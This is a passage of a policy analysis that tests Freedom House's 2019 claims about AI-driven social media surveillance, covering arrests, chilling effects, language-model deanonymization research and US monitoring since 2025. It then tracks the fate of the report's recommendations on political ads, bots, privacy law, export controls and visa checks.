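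In the last case, about 92 percent of the posts that the better tool flags are flagged correctly. Errors are therefore a good objection to searching everyone's posts for rare threats, but a poor objection to political repression, which becomes easier as the tools improve. Shahbaz and Funk object to both the errors and the repression. A government could answer the first objection by buying more accurate software, but that would make the second more serious.

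### Do the tools lead to arrests?

Shahbaz and Funk report that people were arrested for online speech in 47 countries, a record at the time, and predict that blanket monitoring "will undoubtedly lead to more arrests." A link between monitoring and arrests is plausible, but the count does not establish one, because police can also arrest someone over a public Facebook post that a neighbor or rival reported.

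In some of Shahbaz and Funk's examples, governments appear to have punished people for online activity without the new tools. A Vietnamese court sentenced the environmentalist Lê Đình Lượng to 20 years in prison, partly for Facebook posts, weeks before the government announced its surveillance unit. Kazakhstan stepped up arrests for online activity while its automated system was still unfinished.

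An overlap between the 40 countries in one group and the 47 in the other would be weak evidence that monitoring leads to arrests. At least 22 of the 65 countries must be in both groups, and about 29 would be expected by chance. If the true number were higher, the reason could still be that governments inclined to jail critics are also more likely to buy software for finding them. A better test would compare arrests before and after governments adopted monitoring, with other countries as a control group.

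Later counts rose and then leveled off. According to Axios' *Power shifts from Big Tech as digital crackdowns intensify* (2021), officials in 56 of 70 countries had arrested or convicted people for online speech. Shahbaz, Funk and Vesteinsson reported legal repercussions in at least 53 countries in 2022. Freedom House found arrests in at least 56 of 72 countries in 2024 and at least 57 of 72 in its 2025 edition, again a record. But the share of assessed countries rose from 72 percent in 2019 to 80 percent in 2021 and was 79 percent in 2025. The share did not keep rising as the tools improved, although these counts would not show an increase from ten arrests to a thousand within one country.

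### Self-censorship

Shahbaz and Funk call the chilling effect of surveillance on speech "well documented." There is good evidence that awareness of surveillance changes some people's behavior. In *Chilling Effects* (2016), Jonathon Penney found that views of Wikipedia articles on terrorism-related topics fell sharply after Edward Snowden revealed mass surveillance by the US National Security Agency in June 2013. In an experiment for *Under Surveillance* (2016), Elizabeth Stoycheff reminded some Americans that the government monitors online activity. The reminder made some participants less willing to voice an opinion they thought others would reject.

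Neither study tested AI tools, and both took place in a democracy where speaking out rarely leads to prison. Jennifer Pan and Alexandra Siegel studied a harsher setting in *How Saudi Crackdowns Fail to Silence Online Dissent* (2020). They analyzed more than 300 million tweets and found that Saudis imprisoned by the government criticized it less afterward, but their followers criticized it more. Automated monitoring might weaken those followers' safety in numbers by making them easier to find, but the study did not test this.

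### What language models changed

The monitoring systems of 2019 mostly sorted posts into categories that engineers had chosen. Large language models can process slang, many languages and long conversations, and an analyst can describe in ordinary words what to look for. In *The Repressive Power of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Funk, Shahbaz and Vesteinsson argued that AI was making surveillance and censorship easier, faster and cheaper. They also counted at least 21 countries whose laws required or encouraged platforms to use machine learning to remove disfavored speech, so governments there can have platforms scan posts on their behalf.

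Experiments in *Beyond Memorization* (2023), by Robin Staab and colleagues, support the claim about cost. The researchers gave language models comments from the discussion site Reddit, where most people use pseudonyms, and asked the models to infer traits such as location, income and sex. The best model's first guess was correct up to 85 percent of the time, and using it cost about a hundredth as much as using human investigators.

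Simon Lermen and colleagues went further in *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (2026) and tried to identify the people behind pseudonyms. In one test, they matched accounts on the forum Hacker News to profiles on the professional network LinkedIn. Their system found up to 68 percent of the true matches, and one in ten of the matches it made pointed to the wrong person. The best older method found almost none. To check the results, the researchers used people who had openly linked their accounts, who may be easier to identify than someone trying to hide. Even so, this is a much larger change than a few points of accuracy in sentiment analysis, because many dissidents rely on pseudonyms for protection.

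AI developers have caught users seeking help with such tools. In February 2025, OpenAI reported banning accounts that had used ChatGPT to debug code and write sales material for a system that, according to its promoters, would track posts about protests in Western countries, such as demonstrations over China's human rights record, and report them to Chinese security services. In October 2025, it reported that users who appeared to be linked to Chinese government entities had asked for help designing tools to scan social media for political, ethnic or religious content. OpenAI could not confirm that anyone had used these tools, so its reports have some of the same weaknesses as Semptian's sales emails. A developer can also detect only requests made on its own service, and a government can run an open model on its own computers.

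### US monitoring since 2025

In March 2025, officials told reporters that the State Department would use AI to review the social media accounts of tens of thousands of student visa holders for apparent support for Hamas. Freedom House reports that the administration revoked the visas of several foreign nationals over nonviolent online expression and detained them for one to two months. It is unclear how much AI contributed. At a trial that July, a Homeland Security official testified that many of the names his team investigated had come from Canary Mission, a website that lists pro-Palestinian activists, so, as with the 2019 border list, someone had already selected those names.

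According to Vesteinsson, federal law enforcement also carried out "extensive surveillance" of online activists who mobilized against ICE's presence in Minnesota, and prosecuted online journalists who covered the protests. Hendrix and Jahangir (2026), in *Age Checks, AI Regulation and Censorship Put Internet Freedom Under Pressure*, make the stronger claim that this was "mass surveillance." Vesteinsson does not say how many people the agencies watched or whether they used AI. The case is good evidence that a democracy monitored protesters, which Shahbaz and Funk had warned about, but not that the monitoring depended on automated tools.

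In February 2026, the US Defense Department demanded that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, permit all lawful uses of them. Anthropic refused to drop its bans on mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The department labeled the company a supply-chain risk, and Anthropic sued. American agencies can legally buy a great deal of personal data from brokers and read public posts, and a language model could combine these records into a profile of almost anyone. A rule that permitted all lawful uses would leave few obstacles to such profiling.

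Some governments have found ways to identify people without such inference. Russia has promoted Max, a state-backed messaging app. Freedom House describes it as full of surveillance features, according to Hendrix's *Freedom House Charts 'Seismic Shifts' on the Global Internet* (2026). In Iran, people who bought "Internet Pro" packages to reach the global internet in 2026 had to consent to surveillance. Turkey's parliament passed a bill that April to keep children under 15 off social media by checking ages through a government identity system. Vesteinsson warns that this would tie every account to a real name, in a country where police routinely arrest people for criticizing the president online.

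## What the report asked of governments and companies, and what they did

Freedom House's *Freedom on the Net 2019* ends with recommendations to governments, companies and civil society for securing elections, preventing abusive surveillance and protecting internet freedom. Most of the specific requests concern the United States, and three of them mention bills that were then before Congress.

To secure elections, Freedom House asked Congress to pass the Honest Ads Act, which would have required large platforms to keep a public file of campaign ads, with a copy of each ad, its target audience, its number of views and the buyer's contact details. Freedom House also backed a bill to make operators disclose bots that imitate people, and another to require paper ballots and audits in federal elections. It asked companies to vet political ads, set up rapid response teams before major votes, and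 share information about malicious activity with each other and with governments.

The report recommended strict oversight of government monitoring programs, with audits, penalties for misuse and remedies for people harmed. It called for agencies to stop monitoring peaceful protests and end the blanket collection of social media data for visas. It urged Congress to pass a federal privacy law, restrict exports of monitoring tools and require exporters to report each year on human rights. It also called for companies to disclose who could obtain user data through their APIs.

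To protect internet freedom more broadly, the report asked governments to end shutdowns, stop arresting people for nonviolent speech, and keep platforms' broad protection from liability for what users post. It asked companies to assess the human rights risks of a new market before entering it and to refuse to sell equipment that police would probably misuse. It asked civil society groups to warn of election interference early, investigate surveillance tools, and teach the public about censorship.

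| Request | What followed | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Public files of political ads | US bills stalled; the EU passed its own rules | EU only, and Google and Meta stopped selling political ads there |
| Disclosure of bots | US bill stalled; California and the EU acted | Partial |
| US federal privacy law | Bills in 2022 and 2024 stalled | No comprehensive law |
| Export controls and yearly company reports | US listed some vendors; EU widened licensing | Partial, without the company reports |
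| No blanket collection for visas | US collected more | Opposite of the request |
| Election teams and information sharing | Growth until 2020, later cuts | Much reduced |

### Records of political advertising

The Honest Ads Act had support from both parties. Its main Senate sponsor, Democrat Amy Klobuchar, asked for unanimous consent to take the 2019 bill out of committee, according to the record of the U.S. Congress. A single senator can block such a request, and the bill died in committee, according to LegiScan's *Honest Ads Act* (2019). Klobuchar introduced it again in 2022 and 2023, but ProPublica's *Bills Similar to S.1989 in Other Congresses* lists no action on either version beyond referral to a committee. The House of Representatives passed similar provisions in 2019 and 2021 as part of a much larger voting bill, which the Senate did not pass.

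The Federal Election Commission (FEC) took a smaller step in December 2022, when it clarified that paid political ads on websites and apps must state who paid for them. It did not create a public file. Facebook and Google had opened their own ad archives in 2018, so researchers can already see much of what the bill would have required. But the companies decide what the archives contain and how long to keep them.

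The European Union went further with a regulation adopted in March 2024 and applied since October 2025. Political ads must carry a label and a notice giving the sponsor, the amount paid and any targeting. Advertisers cannot target people by profiling them on sensitive data such as religion or political opinions, and sponsors from outside the EU cannot buy ads in the three months before a vote. Google and Meta, Facebook's parent company, responded by ending political advertising in the EU, blaming the rules' complexity and legal uncertainty.

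Freedom House had asked for transparent political ads, not an end to them. The withdrawal ends paid targeting on the largest platforms, but it also deprives new parties of a cheap way to reach voters, while established politicians keep their followings. Some of the money will probably move to paid influencers, who are harder to track. A narrower law might have avoided this. The Honest Ads Act would mostly have required records that Google and Facebook already kept, while the EU regulation also restricts targeting and covers many ads about political issues.

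The Honest Ads Act would not have closed the gap in AI disclosure that the 2026 US midterms exposed. By September 4, researchers had identified at least 164 political ads made or enhanced with AI, according to the Wesleyan Media Project's *At Least $80 Million Spent on AI Ads This Cycle* (2026). Rogelberg's *Political campaigns have poured $137 million on AI-made ads* (2026) put spending at $137 million by late October and reported that more than 70 percent of AI campaign videos carried no disclosure. The real number of AI-made ads is probably higher, because researchers can count only the ones they recognize.

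Ridout and Franz (2026), in *We've tracked $80M of spending on almost 170 AI‑generated political ads*, attribute the missing disclosures to a patchwork of state laws. Dale Leal (2026), in *Political ads made with AI break into the midterms campaign*, notes that no federal rule filled the gaps. The Honest Ads Act would have recorded who bought an ad but not how they made it. U.S. Congress' *AI Ads Act* (2026), introduced that July, would instead clarify that the ban on fraudulently posing as another campaign covers AI-generated content, which is how the FEC had already interpreted it in 2024. Unless state law requires a label, a campaign could still openly pay for a synthetic video without telling viewers how it was made.

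### Disclosure of bots

The Bot Disclosure and Accountability Act would have authorized the Federal Trade Commission to require public disclosure of bots that imitate people. It would also have banned candidates, campaigns and political organizations from using them. The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee on July 16, 2019, according to the bill tracker Legilist, and never became law.

California already had a law, in force since July 1, 2019, that makes it illegal to use an undisclosed bot to deceive someone in order to sell them something or influence their vote. The duty to disclose falls on whoever runs the bot, not on the platform. The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, has required developers since August 2026 to make sure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, unless it is obvious.

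A rule requiring labels on bots could deter domestic parties, because a regulator can identify and fine them and they have reputations to lose. Foreign intelligence agencies would certainly ignore it. The proposed ban on campaign bots would be easier to enforce than a labeling rule, because investigators would only have to show that the campaign ran the bots. Both measures require an independent regulator, but in many of the countries Freedom House criticized, the incumbent who benefits from the bots also controls the police and the courts. Labeling bots also would not affect human volunteers, such as those who spread party messages in India in 2019.

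### A federal privacy law

Congress came closest to passing a comprehensive privacy law in July 2022, when a House committee approved the American Data Privacy and Protection Act by 53 votes to 2. The full House never voted on it. A successor, the American Privacy Rights Act, stalled in 2024 after House leaders objected and the committee canceled its vote. Congress has passed only narrower privacy laws, including a 2024 ban on data brokers selling Americans' sensitive data to China, Russia, Iran or North Korea.

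Freedom House wanted a federal privacy law that "harmonizes rules among the 50 states." This condition made agreement harder because California's representatives feared that a uniform standard would weaken their state's stronger protections. By 2025, about 20 states had comprehensive privacy laws, so Congress would have to override more state laws to make the rules uniform.

Most of these bills dealt with companies' use of data, but Freedom House also wanted governments to need judicial authorization to access it. The Supreme Court had ruled in 2018 that police generally need a warrant to get a person's location history from a phone company, but agencies could still buy similar data from brokers. In April 2024, the House passed the Fourth Amendment Is Not For Sale Act, which would have required agencies to get a court order for the data they were buying. The Senate did not take it up.

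### Export controls

Freedom House wanted the United States to add monitoring technology, including tools that use machine learning, to its list of controlled exports, and to restrict sales to any country rated Partly Free or Not Free "by any Freedom House publication." The US government mostly acted against particular companies instead. In October 2019, the Commerce Department put 28 Chinese organizations on its Entity List over repression in Xinjiang, so American firms needed a license to supply them. In 2020, the department began to weigh human rights in more licensing decisions, and the State Department published voluntary guidance for sellers of surveillance products. The Commerce Department added the Israeli spyware company NSO Group to the Entity List in November 2021.

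The EU's dual-use regulation of 2021 covers items specially designed for covert surveillance, so it may not cover software that only reads public posts. Exporters need a license even for an unlisted item if the authorities tell them that the buyer may use it for internal repression or serious human rights violations. An exporter that discovers such a risk must report it. Member states also give the European Commission data on license applications for its annual report, but this is less than Freedom House wanted, which was for each exporter to report on its customers, checks and known abuses.

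In March 2023, the 36 member states of the Freedom Online Coalition, a group of governments that promotes internet freedom, and eight other countries adopted principles on government use of surveillance technology. The principles are voluntary, according to ICNL's *Freedom Online Coalition Publishes Guiding Principles on Government Use of Surveillance Technologies* (2023).

Export controls by democracies cannot stop Chinese and Russian companies from selling surveillance technology, so a government that cannot buy it from an American company may buy it from a Chinese one. Several of Freedom House's examples involve Chinese or Russian companies. The Chinese company Knowlesys planned to demonstrate how to "monitor public opinion for election" at a 2020 trade show in Dubai. The Russian-linked supplier in the disputed Kazakh case was already under US sanctions.

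But democracies also supplied a great deal of surveillance technology and training. Companies from the United States, the United Kingdom, Italy, Israel and India were also due to attend the Dubai show. The Intercept reported in July 2019 that even Semptian, the Chinese vendor with the cheap mass monitoring system, was working with IBM and the American chipmaker Xilinx on faster processors. In September 2018, US Army personnel taught Philippine officials how to develop a social media monitoring unit. In April 2019, Bangladesh's Rapid Action Battalion got approval to travel to the United States for training on location-based monitoring software. The US government could end such training on its own. In December 2021, it imposed sanctions on the battalion over human rights abuses.

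Pressure on one government can also spread to others. The same month the United States listed NSO, the Israeli newspaper Calcalist reported that Israel had cut the number of countries that could buy cyber tools from its companies from 102 to 37. Controls can therefore make good tools scarcer and more expensive, and stop democracies from contributing to abuse. They probably do less against social media monitoring than against spyware, because public posts are easy to collect and anyone can download a capable language model.

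Tying the controls to Freedom House's ratings would have created other problems. They would have covered at least the 50 countries that Freedom on the Net did not rate Free in 2019, including South Korea, which scored 64. They would have exempted the United Kingdom, even though the London police reportedly kept files on activists. They would also have given a private organization a direct say in American trade law.

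A rule based on the buyer and the intended use, like the EU's, fits the problem better than one based on Freedom House's ratings. It could block a sale to an abusive police unit in a Free country and allow one to a well-supervised agency in a Partly Free country. The best argument for the ratings is that they are public and diplomats cannot easily soften them to please an ally. Freedom House also wanted domestic oversight of monitoring in every country, so it did not ignore abuses in Free ones.

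### Social media checks for visas

On May 31, 2019, the last day of the report's coverage period, the US State Department began asking nearly all visa applicants for the social media usernames they had used in the previous five years. It had estimated that this would affect about 15 million people a year. In 2021, the White House budget office rejected a Homeland Security plan to collect usernames from other groups of travelers and immigrants, because the department had not shown that the information was useful. In 2023, the New York Times, citing internal documents, reported that intelligence officials had found the usernames added "no value" to screening.

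The government expanded the practice anyway. In June 2025, the State Department told applicants for student and exchange visas to make their profiles public, and that December it extended the instruction to applicants for H-1B skilled-worker visas and their families. The same month, US Customs and Border Protection proposed making usernames mandatory for visitors from countries whose citizens do not need a visa for short trips.

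Border searches of phones and laptops also increased. Freedom House reported 8,503 searches in fiscal year 2015 and 33,295 in 2018, a rise of 292 percent, while inbound travel grew by less than 3 percent. There were about 47,000 in 2024. These searches affect a tiny fraction of travelers, but the username requirement covers nearly everyone who applies for a visa.

Supporters of the checks can argue that nobody has a right to a visa and that consular officers have always looked into applicants' backgrounds. That is a reasonable defense of reading one applicant's posts when there is a specific concern, but a weak defense of collecting everyone's, because a dangerous applicant can leave out an account and honest applicants have to worry about an old joke or a friend's comment. The posts may also reveal the opinions of American relatives and friends, who have not applied for visas.

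### Election teams and information sharing

Companies did much of what Freedom House asked. In September 2019, Facebook hosted Google, Microsoft, Twitter and US security agencies to plan for the 2020 election, and regular meetings followed. As late as February 2024, 20 technology companies signed an agreement in Munich to work against deceptive AI content in that year's elections.

Twitter, which Elon Musk bought in 2022 and renamed X, cut its election integrity staff in 2023, and Meta ended its American fact-checking program in January 2025. The US government also cut back in 2025. In February, the Justice Department disbanded the FBI's Foreign Influence Task Force, and the federal cybersecurity agency paused its election security work. In April, the State Department closed its office for countering foreign disinformation. These cuts left even companies that kept their election teams with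 fewer officials to share information with.

Freedom House asked companies to share more about malicious activity with governments and also to limit governments' access to user data. These requests can conflict, but companies can meet both by sharing evidence about fake accounts, such as technical addresses and coordinated posting patterns, and withholding bulk data about ordinary users. Companies can also control who has access to their data. Facebook and Twitter cut off Geofeedia's access in 2016 after the American Civil Liberties Union revealed that it was marketing to police a tool for monitoring protesters.

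That distinction depends on who decides what counts as malicious. Freedom House took the idea from a US Senate committee's inquiry into Russian interference, but it recommended sharing with "governments" in general, even though its research had found that most interference was domestic. The Philippine unit that the US Army helped train was supposed to fight extremist disinformation, but the country's government freely called its critics terrorists. Such a government could use a list of suspicious accounts against those critics.

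Americans on the right made a related complaint, that their own government had pressured platforms into removing lawful speech. A federal judge agreed in 2023, but the Supreme Court dismissed the case in June 2024 without deciding how much pressure officials may apply, because the plaintiffs had not shown that they had standing to sue.

### Regulating conduct, not content

Freedom House advised governments to keep platforms' "safe harbor" from liability for most user posts and "focus new regulations on conduct, not content." Such conduct would include running networks of fake accounts or hiding who paid for an ad. Regulators could punish either without deciding whether a political claim was true.

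Much of the harm Freedom House described came from content that real people shared willingly, and a rule against fake accounts doesn't stop a false rumor in a family's WhatsApp group. Conduct is also hard to separate from content when a platform's software recommends a post to millions of people, because the company has acted, but its action is harmful only if the post is. A platform that is safe from liability also has less reason to spend money on either problem.

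The strongest reply is how governments have used content laws. Bangladesh used its 2018 ban on online "propaganda" to arrest an editor. Vesteinsson gives newer examples. In February 2026, India required labels on AI-generated content but cut the time platforms had to remove posts flagged by the authorities from 36 hours to three, which leaves little time to check whether a post is satire. In the Mexican state of San Luis Potosí, the authorities used a law on AI-generated disinformation to detain two online journalists, although the law exempted journalism.

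The EU's Digital Services Act comes closest to what Freedom House asked for. Platforms keep their conditional protection from liability, but the largest must assess risks, publish ad archives and give vetted researchers access to data. In December 2025, the European Commission fined X €120 million for failures in its ad archive and researcher access, and for misleading users with its paid "verified" badges. The Commission did not have to judge whether any post was true to find these violations. Such rules make manipulation easier to detect, but false stories can still spread.

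### How the advice changed

By 2022, Freedom House was asking governments to follow the International Principles on the Application of Human Rights to Communications Surveillance, which require surveillance to be legal, necessary and proportionate. Freedom House's *Policy Recommendations* (2025) also applies the principles to AI tools and social media monitoring. It still supports the safe harbor and calls for privacy laws, but names no US bill and does not mention export controls.

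Freedom House still sought action against vendors. In March 2025, it released a template that civil society groups could use to report harmful surveillance products to regulators, and it added a British version that December (Freedom House 2025). The templates suit the way governments have used their powers, against one company at a time.

In 2025, Freedom House added a safeguard that its 2019 advice on working with governments lacked. It said companies should first assess whether a state body is independent and free of political interference, and should consult civil society in that country. A company with many users in a country may still find it hard to tell the government that its election commission has failed that assessment. Freedom House also asked companies to invest in trust and safety staff, give researchers more access to data and develop watermarks for AI-generated content, though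 it admitted that watermarks are no "silver-bullet solution."

According to Hendrix and Jahangir, the 2026 recommendations on shutdowns, surveillance tools and digital security are "much the same as prior years," but there is added support for satellite internet and a call for policymakers to consider internet freedom in decisions about AI agents. At the launch event, Jennifer Brody of Freedom House also called for resisting rules that would make VPN providers log users' activity, and for protecting children through platform design instead of identity checks.

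Brody presented satellite service as a way to prevent governments from imposing total blackouts. It would help, but Iran's 88-day shutdown in 2026 suggests it would not be enough. Vesteinsson reports that the authorities jammed Starlink's satellite signals, and that a man accused of having a Starlink terminal died as a result of his violent arrest.
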